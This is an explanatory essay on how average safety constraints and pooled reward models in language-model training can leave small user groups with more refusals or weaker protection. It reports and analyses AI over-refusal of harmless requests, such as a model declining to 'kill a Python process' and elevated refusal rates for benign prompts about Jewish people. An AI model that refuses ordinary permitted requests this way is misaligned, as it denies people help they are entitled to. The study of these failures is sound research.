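# How average safety constraints in language-model training affect small groups of users

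## How training balances helpfulness against safety

Developers train language models to answer what users ask and to withhold answers that would do harm, but these goals can conflict. One way to balance them is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping its measured harm, averaged over all prompts, below a limit. This limit does not control how refusals and weaker answers are distributed across groups of users, so a small group can lose a good deal of help while the overall figures barely change.

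In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available models. One test message, written in casual English, expressed the speaker's love for their people and pride in being Jewish. Meta's Llama-3-8B answered that it could not provide a response that people might perceive as discriminatory. Nothing in the message called for a refusal, and the same model refused only 2.80% of a broad set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

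A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 0.53% of the Wikipedia prompts. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, it refused 8.61% of all benign prompts but 16.32% of the benign prompts about Jewish people. The fair comparison is between the two ToxiGen rates, since they come from the same collection. Such a gap barely changes the average when the group is small. If a group writes 1% of all harmless prompts and is refused 30% of the time, while everyone else is refused 1% of the time, the overall refusal rate is 1.29%.

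### Why a model refuses harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing or hedging on a request that is safe to answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes it to superficial similarity to harmful requests. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is routine in programming, but the wording resembles questions about killing an animal. When Hasan and Biswas asked Llama-2 that question, it declined to help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

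*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why safety-trained models refuse harmless requests. Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless material, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and the paper suggests that the model learns to associate this material with refusal too. To test this, Xue and colleagues had another model remove the harmful part of training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open it and retrieve them legally.

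A Llama 3 model refused 3.63% of these cleaned requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When ordinary harmless examples carried 80% of the training weight, it refused 71.37% of the requests and 45.38% of the versions that Xue and colleagues had reworded until little of the original remained. The lower rate for the reworded versions is good evidence that similarity to the harmful examples causes the refusals, at least in the small models tested.

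Applying the filing cabinet example to people is an inference. Abuse directed at a minority names that minority, so a model trained on safety data full of such abuse could learn to refuse requests that merely mention the group. Hasan and Biswas observe that identity words alone can trigger a refusal. They suspect that gaps in the coverage of safety data cause the uneven treatment of groups, but note that they cannot verify this from the models' behaviour.

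### From human comparisons to a trained model

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual three phases. In the first, a developer fine-tunes a general language model on good examples of the task. The result serves as the reference model, and the developer measures how far later training moves the model from it.

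In the second phase the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. People still do this work for the newest systems: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers. The comparisons train a reward model, a separate network that gives every response a score for helpfulness. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B for prompt x depends on their scores r:

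P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected.

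The formula depends only on differences between scores. If every response to one prompt gained ten points, the predicted choices would stay the same, and Rafailov and colleagues prove this for the general case. Comparisons therefore rank the answers to a single prompt but do not put answers to different prompts on a common scale. This causes difficulty when someone wants to average scores over prompts and hold the average to a limit.

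In the third phase the developer trains the language model itself to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The coefficient β sets how much the reward must rise to justify a given divergence. The reward and KL terms are both averages over the training prompts, so a group with 1% of the prompts has 1% of the weight.

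Without the penalty, the model could drift into responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the first problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of them. The two reward models broadly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement came from its particular errors.

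The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and one earns one more point of reward, the ideal trained model gives that response 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and 7.4 times as often when β is 0.5. Because the reward scales the reference model's probabilities, a good answer that the reference model almost never produces needs a very large reward advantage to become common.

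Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for r and insert the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving a loss that the language model can minimise directly on the comparisons: −E[log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])]. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger step where the model ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for leaving the reference model is still implicit in the loss through π₀. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the older procedure in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss is still an average over comparisons, so groups with few comparisons contribute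 little to it.

### Two scores and one budget

A single score for "better" is ambiguous when the prompt is dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised reply is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. An annotator with only one vote must decide how much weight to give each quality, and the training data does not record that decision. Dai and colleagues therefore have annotators rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

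Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some crowd workers sought help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. Refusing was also easier to learn than helping, since a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. In an early experiment, the trained model reached the top of the harmlessness range while its helpfulness could still improve.

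*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports tests of 54 reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On safe prompts that look unsafe, the models trained only on harmlessness data ranked a proper answer above a refusal in 5.76% of cases, although they chose correctly in 98.67% of the cases where refusing was right. The models trained on both kinds of data correctly judged, on average, only 57% of the responses on helpfulness tasks and 62% of those on harmlessness tasks that at least one model trained on a single kind had judged correctly.

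Tanwar and Atanasova got this result with small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handle a mixture better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in their 52-billion-parameter model. Interference may therefore be a weaker reason for separate scores in large systems. A more practical reason, which applies at any size, is that a developer needs a separate measure of harm to set a limit on it. A cost model provides this by scoring how harmful a response is, with higher scores meaning more harm.

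The limit works like a household budget. Suppose a family wants to enjoy eating out as much as it can on £400 a month. It could require each meal to bring a minimum amount of enjoyment per pound, raising the minimum when it overspends and lowering it when money is left over. The £400 is the constraint and the minimum is the multiplier. Now suppose someone records one child's meals at double their price. Those meals are the first to fall below the minimum, the monthly total comes in under £400, and a parent who checks only the total will find nothing wrong.

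In training, a reward score measures how helpful a response is, and a cost model's score measures how harmful it is. An average safety constraint limits the expected cost over the whole distribution of prompts. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response but relaxed it to an average, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that each response is safe. The model then learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

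Suppose an answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal scores 0 on both. Training favors the answer if λ, the weight on cost, is below 0.75, and the refusal if λ is higher. If the answer is actually harmless and the cost model scored it at 4 only because of its wording, refusing makes nobody safer. It still lowers the average measured cost, which is the only quantity the constraint limits.

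### Whose loss, and what kind

Research uses the word "group" in at least three senses. Sometimes a group is the people who write the prompts. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a model completed 706 text fragments under some stated user identities and refused the same fragments under others, so the content of the fragments cannot explain the difference. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead divides prompts by language, which is easier to observe than identity.

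In other work, the group is the people who label the data. Two communities of annotators may prefer different responses from the same pair, and a reward model fitted to all the comparisons at once will favour the larger community's preferences. Much safety testing instead defines the group by the topic of the prompts. For example, the ToxiGen figures for Llama-3.1-8B cover prompts about Jewish people, regardless of who writes them.

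*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies one method to all three cases, which is mathematically possible because each group is a portion of the data with its own loss. The practical problems differ. A developer can often tell the topic or language from the prompt, but usually doesn't know who wrote it. When annotators disagree about which response deserves the higher score, more prompts will not help. For an average over prompts, it is useful to define a group as a set of prompts that share a user trait, language, dialect or topic. If the trait belongs to the people who label the data, the term "annotator group" avoids confusion.

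A model can harm a group by refusing its harmless requests too often, or by protecting it too little and producing abuse about its members or dangerous answers in its language. Across the 21 models that Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing benign prompts was almost unrelated to the rate of complying harmfully with toxic ones (a correlation of −0.032), so models that refused more did not tend to protect better. The Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of benign prompts in a test of borderline requests and complied harmfully with 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates under 1%.

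That correlation compares finished models from different developers. It does not show that a developer can tighten a given model's safety training without causing more refusals, and the filing-cabinet experiment suggests that the increase can be steep. The measurement of over-refusal is also more reliable than that of harmful compliance. When Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the responses, the judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts and the other to 1.12%.

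Over-refusal and harmful compliance can both affect some groups more than others, and not always the same groups. Hasan and Biswas found frequent refusals of harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups, and weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. Airavata complied with 8.99% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. Yoon and colleagues found that speakers of some languages get both less protection and less help. Reducing over-refusal simply by making a model more permissive could leave such groups worse off.

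Developers track both how often models refuse benign requests and how often they respond badly to harmful ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, and that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. But the overall rate of over-refusal can be low even when the rate is high for a group that writes 1% of the prompts. When does a limit on the average place the burden on a small group, and what can be done about it?

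## What an average safety constraint allows, and who pays for it

Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, their 2023 method, as the first to combine reinforcement learning from human feedback with an explicit safety constraint. Many later methods start from the same objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

Here r is the reward score, c is the cost score and b is the limit. Both averages are over the training prompts and the model's responses, and the usual KL penalty applies.

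Because comparisons do not put responses to different prompts on a common scale, Dai and colleagues also asked annotators to label each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, fraud and self-harm. The cost model learns to give harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores, so zero marks the same boundary for every prompt. A score's distance from zero is less reliable because it also depends on the comparisons. In the second and third rounds of training, the cost models gave only about 85% of test responses a score with the correct sign.

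### Alternating between the model and the multiplier

Training alternates between two updates. In the first, λ stays fixed. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score the answers, and a reinforcement learning step pushes the language model towards a higher value of

(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ)

The division stops the updates from growing as λ rises. The second update changes λ:

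ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost − b)

α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average of recent scores. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is one point above the limit, λ rises to about 1.04. If the average is one point below the limit, λ falls to about 0.96. The moving average is the only information about the prompts that enters this update. If every response costs slightly too much, or one group's responses cost far too much and the rest are fine, λ rises by the same amount as long as the averages match.

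Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two, when they also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke failures. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness, which means it should win about 89% of comparisons between the two.

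Dai and colleagues also trained models with the weight on cost fixed at seven values between 0.01 and 100, to test whether the moving multiplier mattered. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. This is good evidence that the method balances the two goals well overall, at least for a model of this size. But the helpfulness results cover the whole evaluation set, so a small group of users could have received less help without noticeably changing the results.

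### One price for every prompt

The mathematics shows what the trained model should do with each prompt. Hold λ fixed and take a single prompt x. Training maximises the average of r − λc minus the KL penalty. Now define

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) − λc(x, y)]/β) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r − λc and substituting the result turns the quantity to be maximised into

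β log Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on the model π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best possible policy. Its formula is the one for ordinary training, with r − λc in place of r. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this result.

The same λ applies to every prompt, regardless of who wrote it or whether the measured cost is right. The formula does not include the number of similar prompts. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, note that the best policy for the penalised reward does not depend on the distribution of prompts. The same is true here, because r − λc is another reward when λ is fixed.

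The policy for a prompt depends only on differences between the costs of its possible responses. Adding one point to the cost of every response, including refusals, changes Z_λ(x) but not the probabilities. However, it also raises the average cost over all prompts, which can change λ for everyone.

The prompt distribution matters when training sets λ. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost under π_λ never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the right value. If λ must be above zero to meet the limit, the average cost at the solution equals the limit exactly. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, meaning that it measures how much the objective would increase if the limit were slightly looser.

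Chittepu and colleagues tested using the same λ for every prompt, without retraining any weights. For each prompt, a model wrote several responses and the system kept the one with the highest r − λc. With two models of about 3 billion parameters, the responses broke the limit when λ was below the calculated value, and gave up more helpfulness than necessary to meet it when λ was above that value. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, its ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models). λ clearly controls the scores, but there is less evidence of how much it changes what a reader would notice.

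The formula differs from real training in two ways. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, which in effect replaces β with β(1 + λ)/2. This keeps the model closer to the reference model when λ is high, but the rule is still the same for every prompt. More importantly, the proof assumes that the policy can be optimized separately for each prompt, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts.

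### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

Because the constraint covers only the total, a very low cost on one prompt can offset a high cost on another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 although its second response is unsafe.

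The same thing happened in training. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. The multiplier rule predicts this, because λ falls while the average is below the limit, and training then gives less weight to cost relative to reward. The number of unsafe responses fell when Peng and colleagues changed the constraint so that safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones.

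If the unsafe responses go mainly to one group, that group gets less protection than the average implies. Suppose the limit on average cost is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and responses to 95% of prompts average −4. Responses to the other 5% can then average +16, far into the harmful range, and the model still meets the limit.

Under an average constraint, examples with no safety loss can offset large losses on others, even when losses can't be negative. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) studies models that lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them on new data. It considers a constraint that keeps the average safety loss per example at or below μ, where no example's loss is negative. For any threshold τ above μ and any share α with ατ < μ, the paper shows that some distribution of losses satisfies the constraint even though at least a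 share α of the examples lose more than τ. In one such distribution, a share α of the examples lose slightly more than τ and the rest lose nothing.

With μ = 0.1 and τ = 1, for example, 9% of the examples can each lose 1.1 while the average stays at 0.099. If losses can't be negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of examples that can lose more than τ to μ/τ, here 10%. This limit gives a small group little protection. If a group makes up 5% of the examples and no other example loses anything, every example in the group can lose 2 points. When costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, the limit doesn't apply. For example, 99% of responses could have a cost of +1 if the remaining 1% had a cost of −99, because the average would be zero.

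The proposition shows that such distributions are possible, but not how often training produces them. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) provide some evidence in *Every Sample Counts*. They trained a small model to rank search results under an average constraint. It met the requirement by a wide margin on easy examples and missed it badly on hard ones. Tightening the average limit did not remove the large violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated navigation and locomotion, where compliance on average can hide episodes that go far over the safety limit.

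More certainty about the average would not solve this problem for small groups. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) is designed to meet the limit with a chosen probability. This protects a developer against an unlucky sample of test prompts, but the limit still applies to an average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, though that distribution also pools everyone's prompts.

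### A harmless group with high cost scores

Safety compensation can leave a group with too little protection. A group can also lose help that would have been safe if the cost model scores its harmless prompts as harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) lists two such errors, in which the Safe RLHF cost model scored safe responses as unsafe (0.80 and 0.70).

A small calculation shows how using the same penalty weight on cost for all prompts affects such a group. Suppose the model can only answer or refuse, and the reference model does each half of the time. An answer has a reward of 1, and a refusal has a reward and cost of 0. Group A writes 95% of the prompts, and the cost model assigns answers to them a cost of 0.2. Group B writes the other 5%. Its prompts are just as harmless, but the cost model wrongly assigns answers to them a cost of 1.0. The limit on the average cost is 0.175, and β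 is 0.25.

With only two possible responses, the formula for the best policy becomes

P(answer) = σ((1 − λc)/0.25) = σ(4 − 4λc)

Without the constraint, λ is 0 and the model answers 98% of the prompts from both groups. The average cost is then 0.236, which is above the limit of 0.175, so λ rises to about 2 to bring the average down to the limit. An answer to group A now has a net score of 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the model answers 92% of A's prompts. An answer to group B has a net score of 1 − 2 × 1.0 = −1, and the model answers only 2% of B's prompts. The model still answers 87% of all prompts.

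Now suppose the cost model had correctly scored B's answers at 0.2. Every answer would have the same cost, and the model could answer 0.175/0.2 = 87.5% of the prompts from each group. λ would be higher, at about 2.57, so the scoring error lowers the penalty on A's answers. Answers to B would use 0.0088 of the cost budget with correct scores, but they use only 0.0009 with the wrong scores because the model hardly ever answers B. By refusing B, the model frees enough of the budget to answer another 4 in every 100 of A's prompts.

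The error is hard to see in the overall figures. It lowers the share of all prompts that the model answers from 87.5% to 87.1%, and the average cost equals the limit with or without it. The refusals prevent no harm, because B's prompts were never more dangerous than A's.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what the result depends on:

| B's share of prompts | Limit | Measured cost of answering B | λ | Share of A's prompts answered | Share of B's prompts answered | Share of all prompts answered |
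|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.175 | 1.0 | 2.01 | 92% | 2% | 87% |
| 5% | 0.175 | 0.2 (correct) | 2.57 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 0.175 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 95% | 16% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 96% | 37% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.175 | 1.0, and 0.8 for refusing | 4.09 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

In the last row, the cost model adds 0.8 to the score of every response to group B, including refusals. Answering B still scores only 0.2 higher than refusing, so the language model treats both groups alike. But the extra 0.8 uses up budget whatever the language model does, so everyone gets fewer answers. An auditor who wants to know whether a cost model will cause uneven refusals should therefore compare its scores for answers and refusals to the same prompt, because a high average score for a group isn't enough to predict them.

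### When the size of a group matters

At a given λ, a group's size does not affect how often the model refuses its prompts. If λ is 2, the model answers 2% of B's prompts whether B writes 1% or 50% of the total. The harm to B comes from the wrong cost score, and the same scoring error would give a majority group the same refusal rate at that λ.

A group's size can matter because it affects λ. If B wrote half of the prompts, λ would settle at about 1.4 and the model would answer 16% of B's prompts instead of 2%. At λ = 2, the model refuses B so often that B's prompts have an average cost of only 0.018, far below the limit. More prompts from B would therefore lower the overall average, which allows λ to fall.

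A small group can also lose more answers as its share of prompts grows. With a looser limit of 0.2, the model answers 80% of B's prompts when B writes 1% of the total, but only 37% when B writes 5%. At this limit the model still answers B fairly often, so B's measured cost is above the limit and more prompts from B push λ up. In general, λ rises as a group's share grows if the group's average cost is above the limit, and falls if that cost is below it.

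The prompts used to set λ may also differ from those that users write, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that λ may be sensitive to this mismatch. In the example, a developer who set λ using only A's prompts would get 2.57, and the model would then answer about 0.2% of B's prompts.

Scoring errors may also be more likely for a small group, since it usually supplies fewer examples for a cost model to learn from. Any such increase would come from the shortage of data rather than the constraint. With correct scores, the model in the example answers 87.5% of B's prompts regardless of the group's size.

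Shared parameters are another reason why a group's size can matter, even when every cost score is right. Suppose the model cannot distinguish group B's harmless prompts from some similarly worded harmful ones, so it answers both at the same rate. Let λ be 2, and let the cost score be 0.2 for answers to the harmless prompts and 3 for answers to the harmful ones. The net scores are 0.6 and −5, and training acts on their average, weighted by the number of prompts. If harmless prompts make up 95% of the mixture, the average is 0.32 and the model answers 78% of all the prompts. If they make up 20%, the average is −3.88 and the model answers almost none. Real networks fall somewhere between this case and complete separation of the two kinds of prompt. In the filing-cabinet experiment, refusals spread to similar harmless requests, which suggests that separation is far from complete.

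A small group's losses barely move the averages, so a developer could miss them. But when B writes half of the prompts, the misreading lowers the overall answer rate from 87.5% to 55%, and any developer would look for the cause. The training run already produces a reward and a cost for every response, so a developer who can sort prompts by topic or language could track each group's scores as λ changes. That would reveal a sudden rise in refusals, but not whether the cost scores behind them were right.

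### What experiments have measured

The example is a calculation, and the size of the effect depends on the numbers chosen. A direct test would train a language model under an average safety constraint and measure its helpfulness for each group of users. A search of preprints found no such experiment.

The closest result found comes from Hounie and colleagues, who trained a small Llama model with access to software tools to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, saying it was unable to help and answering directly. The constraint concerned the probabilities of right and wrong choices, not harm. Under an average constraint, the model got better at identifying requests it could not fulfil but worse at asking follow-up questions when needed. Setting a separate limit for each example improved both more evenly.

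This shows that a model can improve on an average by doing better on one kind of request while doing worse on another. Rarity probably doesn't explain the imbalance, since the training data contained 3,000 examples of each kind. The average constraint may not be the specific cause either, because a common preference-training loss without one produced a similar imbalance. The categories were types of task, so the result is only indirect evidence about groups of people.

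Yoon and colleagues compared groups of users, but their training did not use an average safety constraint. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 60,000 instructions, balanced across six languages. They then trained one version on another 20,000 ordinary instructions and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. They measured the loss of helpfulness with the Safety Cost, which is the share of comparisons on benign prompts in which a judge finds the model without safety training more helpful.

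The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English speakers lost the most help, even though English's share of the ordinary instructions was no larger than that of the other languages. Yoon and colleagues suggest that speakers of the other languages lost less because safety training had a weaker effect in languages without safety examples.

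## How reward and cost models treat minority preferences and wording

In the two-group example, one wrong cost score caused the model to refuse most of a group's harmless requests. Developers train reward and cost models on people's judgements, and the way they combine those judgements can disadvantage a small group even when every annotator answers carefully.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. A majority supplies 90% of the comparisons and prefers A 80% of the time. A minority supplies the other 10% and prefers A only 10% of the time. If a developer fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, its average loss on this pair is

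−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins and q is the model's predicted probability that A wins. The loss is smallest when q equals p, which here is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove the general result. The best-fitting model predicts

p*(A preferred to B) = Σ η(u) · p_u(A preferred to B)

The sum runs over annotator groups, p_u is the probability that group u prefers A, and η(u) is the group's share of the comparisons. That share can differ greatly from the group's share of users. Li, Fang and colleagues note in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that the people who label preference data are often an uneven sample because of gaps in access and participation.

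The result assumes that some set of scores can reproduce the average. Such scores always exist for one pair of responses but may not exist for three. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best-fitting model gives all three responses the same score, although every group has a clear favourite.

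Reinforcement learning can then amplify the majority's preference. A predicted probability of 0.73 that A is preferred means A's reward is about one point higher than B's. If β is 0.25 and the reference model writes A and B equally often, the ideal trained model writes A 98% of the time. People who prefer B nine times out of ten would then get it only 2% of the time.

Some developers lose information even before fitting the model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard methods reduce split votes to a single majority label. If three annotators drawn at random from the example population vote on each pair, A wins the majority vote 82% of the time, so the model learns 0.82 instead of 0.73. Keeping the vote proportions avoids this, but a Bradley-Terry model can then represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer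 together. The gap looks the same whether everyone slightly prefers A or two groups disagree strongly.

### A lower bound on the mismatch

In the example, the groups' probabilities of preferring A differ by 0.7. The pooled prediction of 0.73 is 0.07 away from the majority's 0.80 and 0.63 away from the minority's 0.10. With two groups, the error for each is always the difference between them multiplied by the other group's share. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this reasoning to more groups and express the mismatch in terms of the reward model's parameters:

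‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

φ* is the parameters of the pooled reward model, and φ_u is the parameters of a model fitted to group u alone. D is the largest norm of the feature vector that represents a prompt and response. Predicted probabilities can change by at most 4D for each unit of change in the parameters, so a large gap between the two models' probabilities implies a gap between their parameters.

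The remaining symbol, ε, measures how unusual group u's preferences are. It equals the distance between u and some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group other than u. For a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference in their probabilities of preferring A. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, so ε is 0.7 in the example. The bound applies when ε is positive.

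The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that the developer has unlimited data. The mismatch therefore comes from disagreement, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not remove it. Chakraborty and colleagues also show a lower bound on how much reward a group loses compared with a model trained for it alone. This bound grows as the group's share shrinks. Neither bound estimates how much worse the answers will seem to the group's members.

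### How accuracy changes with the mix

The factor 1 − η(u) rises only from 0.5 to 0.91 as a group's share falls from half to one in eleven. The accuracy of a reward model can drop much more suddenly. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, then trained one reward model on different mixes of the two. They tested how often it picked the response that each group preferred:

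| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average, groups counted equally | Average, groups weighted as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs as the ratio of majority to minority comparisons rises from 1:1 to 2:1, where the model becomes slightly worse than guessing at predicting the minority's preferences. The drop is this early because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If two groups hold opposite preferences of equal strength, the pooled model ranks responses as the larger group does once that group supplies more than half of the comparisons.

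The last column, calculated from the two groups' accuracies, gives the overall accuracy a developer would measure on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data. It is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, although the minority's accuracy is 28 points lower.

The loss carried over into the language models trained on these rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, the minority's win rate against the starting model fell from 52.0% with the 1:1 mix to 45.1% with the 10:1 mix. Minority win rates fell similarly in two other pairs of simulated groups, while the majorities' win rates changed little. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the consistency across the three pairs is stronger evidence than any single figure.

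Some of the harm from pooling is avoidable because the groups' preferences are compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews regardless of length, and 20% favoured short reviews regardless of tone. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. When training instead targeted whichever group was worse off, the model wrote reviews that were positive and short.

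### Learning a separate reward for each group

A developer can avoid averaging incompatible preferences by fitting several reward models. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and a third technical ones. The method, preference-aware reward learning, sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a simple reward model to each.

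Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% with one pooled model to 67.9% with separate models. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose in all three groups, from 56.2% to 63.5%, from 41.2% to 68.8%, and from 40.3% to 73.1%.

Gopinadh and colleagues use "majority" for the group that the pooled model served best, but each group had 20 raters. The experiment therefore shows that pooling can treat groups of equal size unequally, but it gives little evidence about the effect of size. A pooled model could, for example, suit a group whose preferences lie between those of the others, as the technical group's did for answer length. The researchers also trained only reward models, not a language model. A developer who wants a single language model for everyone must still decide how to balance the separate rewards.

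Real annotators show smaller differences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose reward model on the choices of participants in seven countries. The model predicted 51.6% of choices correctly for Mexico and 64.1% for South Africa. Further training on each country's comparisons raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose nine points for Mexico but fell two for South Africa, so a separate model does not automatically serve a group better.

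### Combining helpfulness and safety

Developers also pool different qualities when they combine separate helpfulness and safety scores into one reward. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which Safe RLHF uses with a weight on cost that changes during training.

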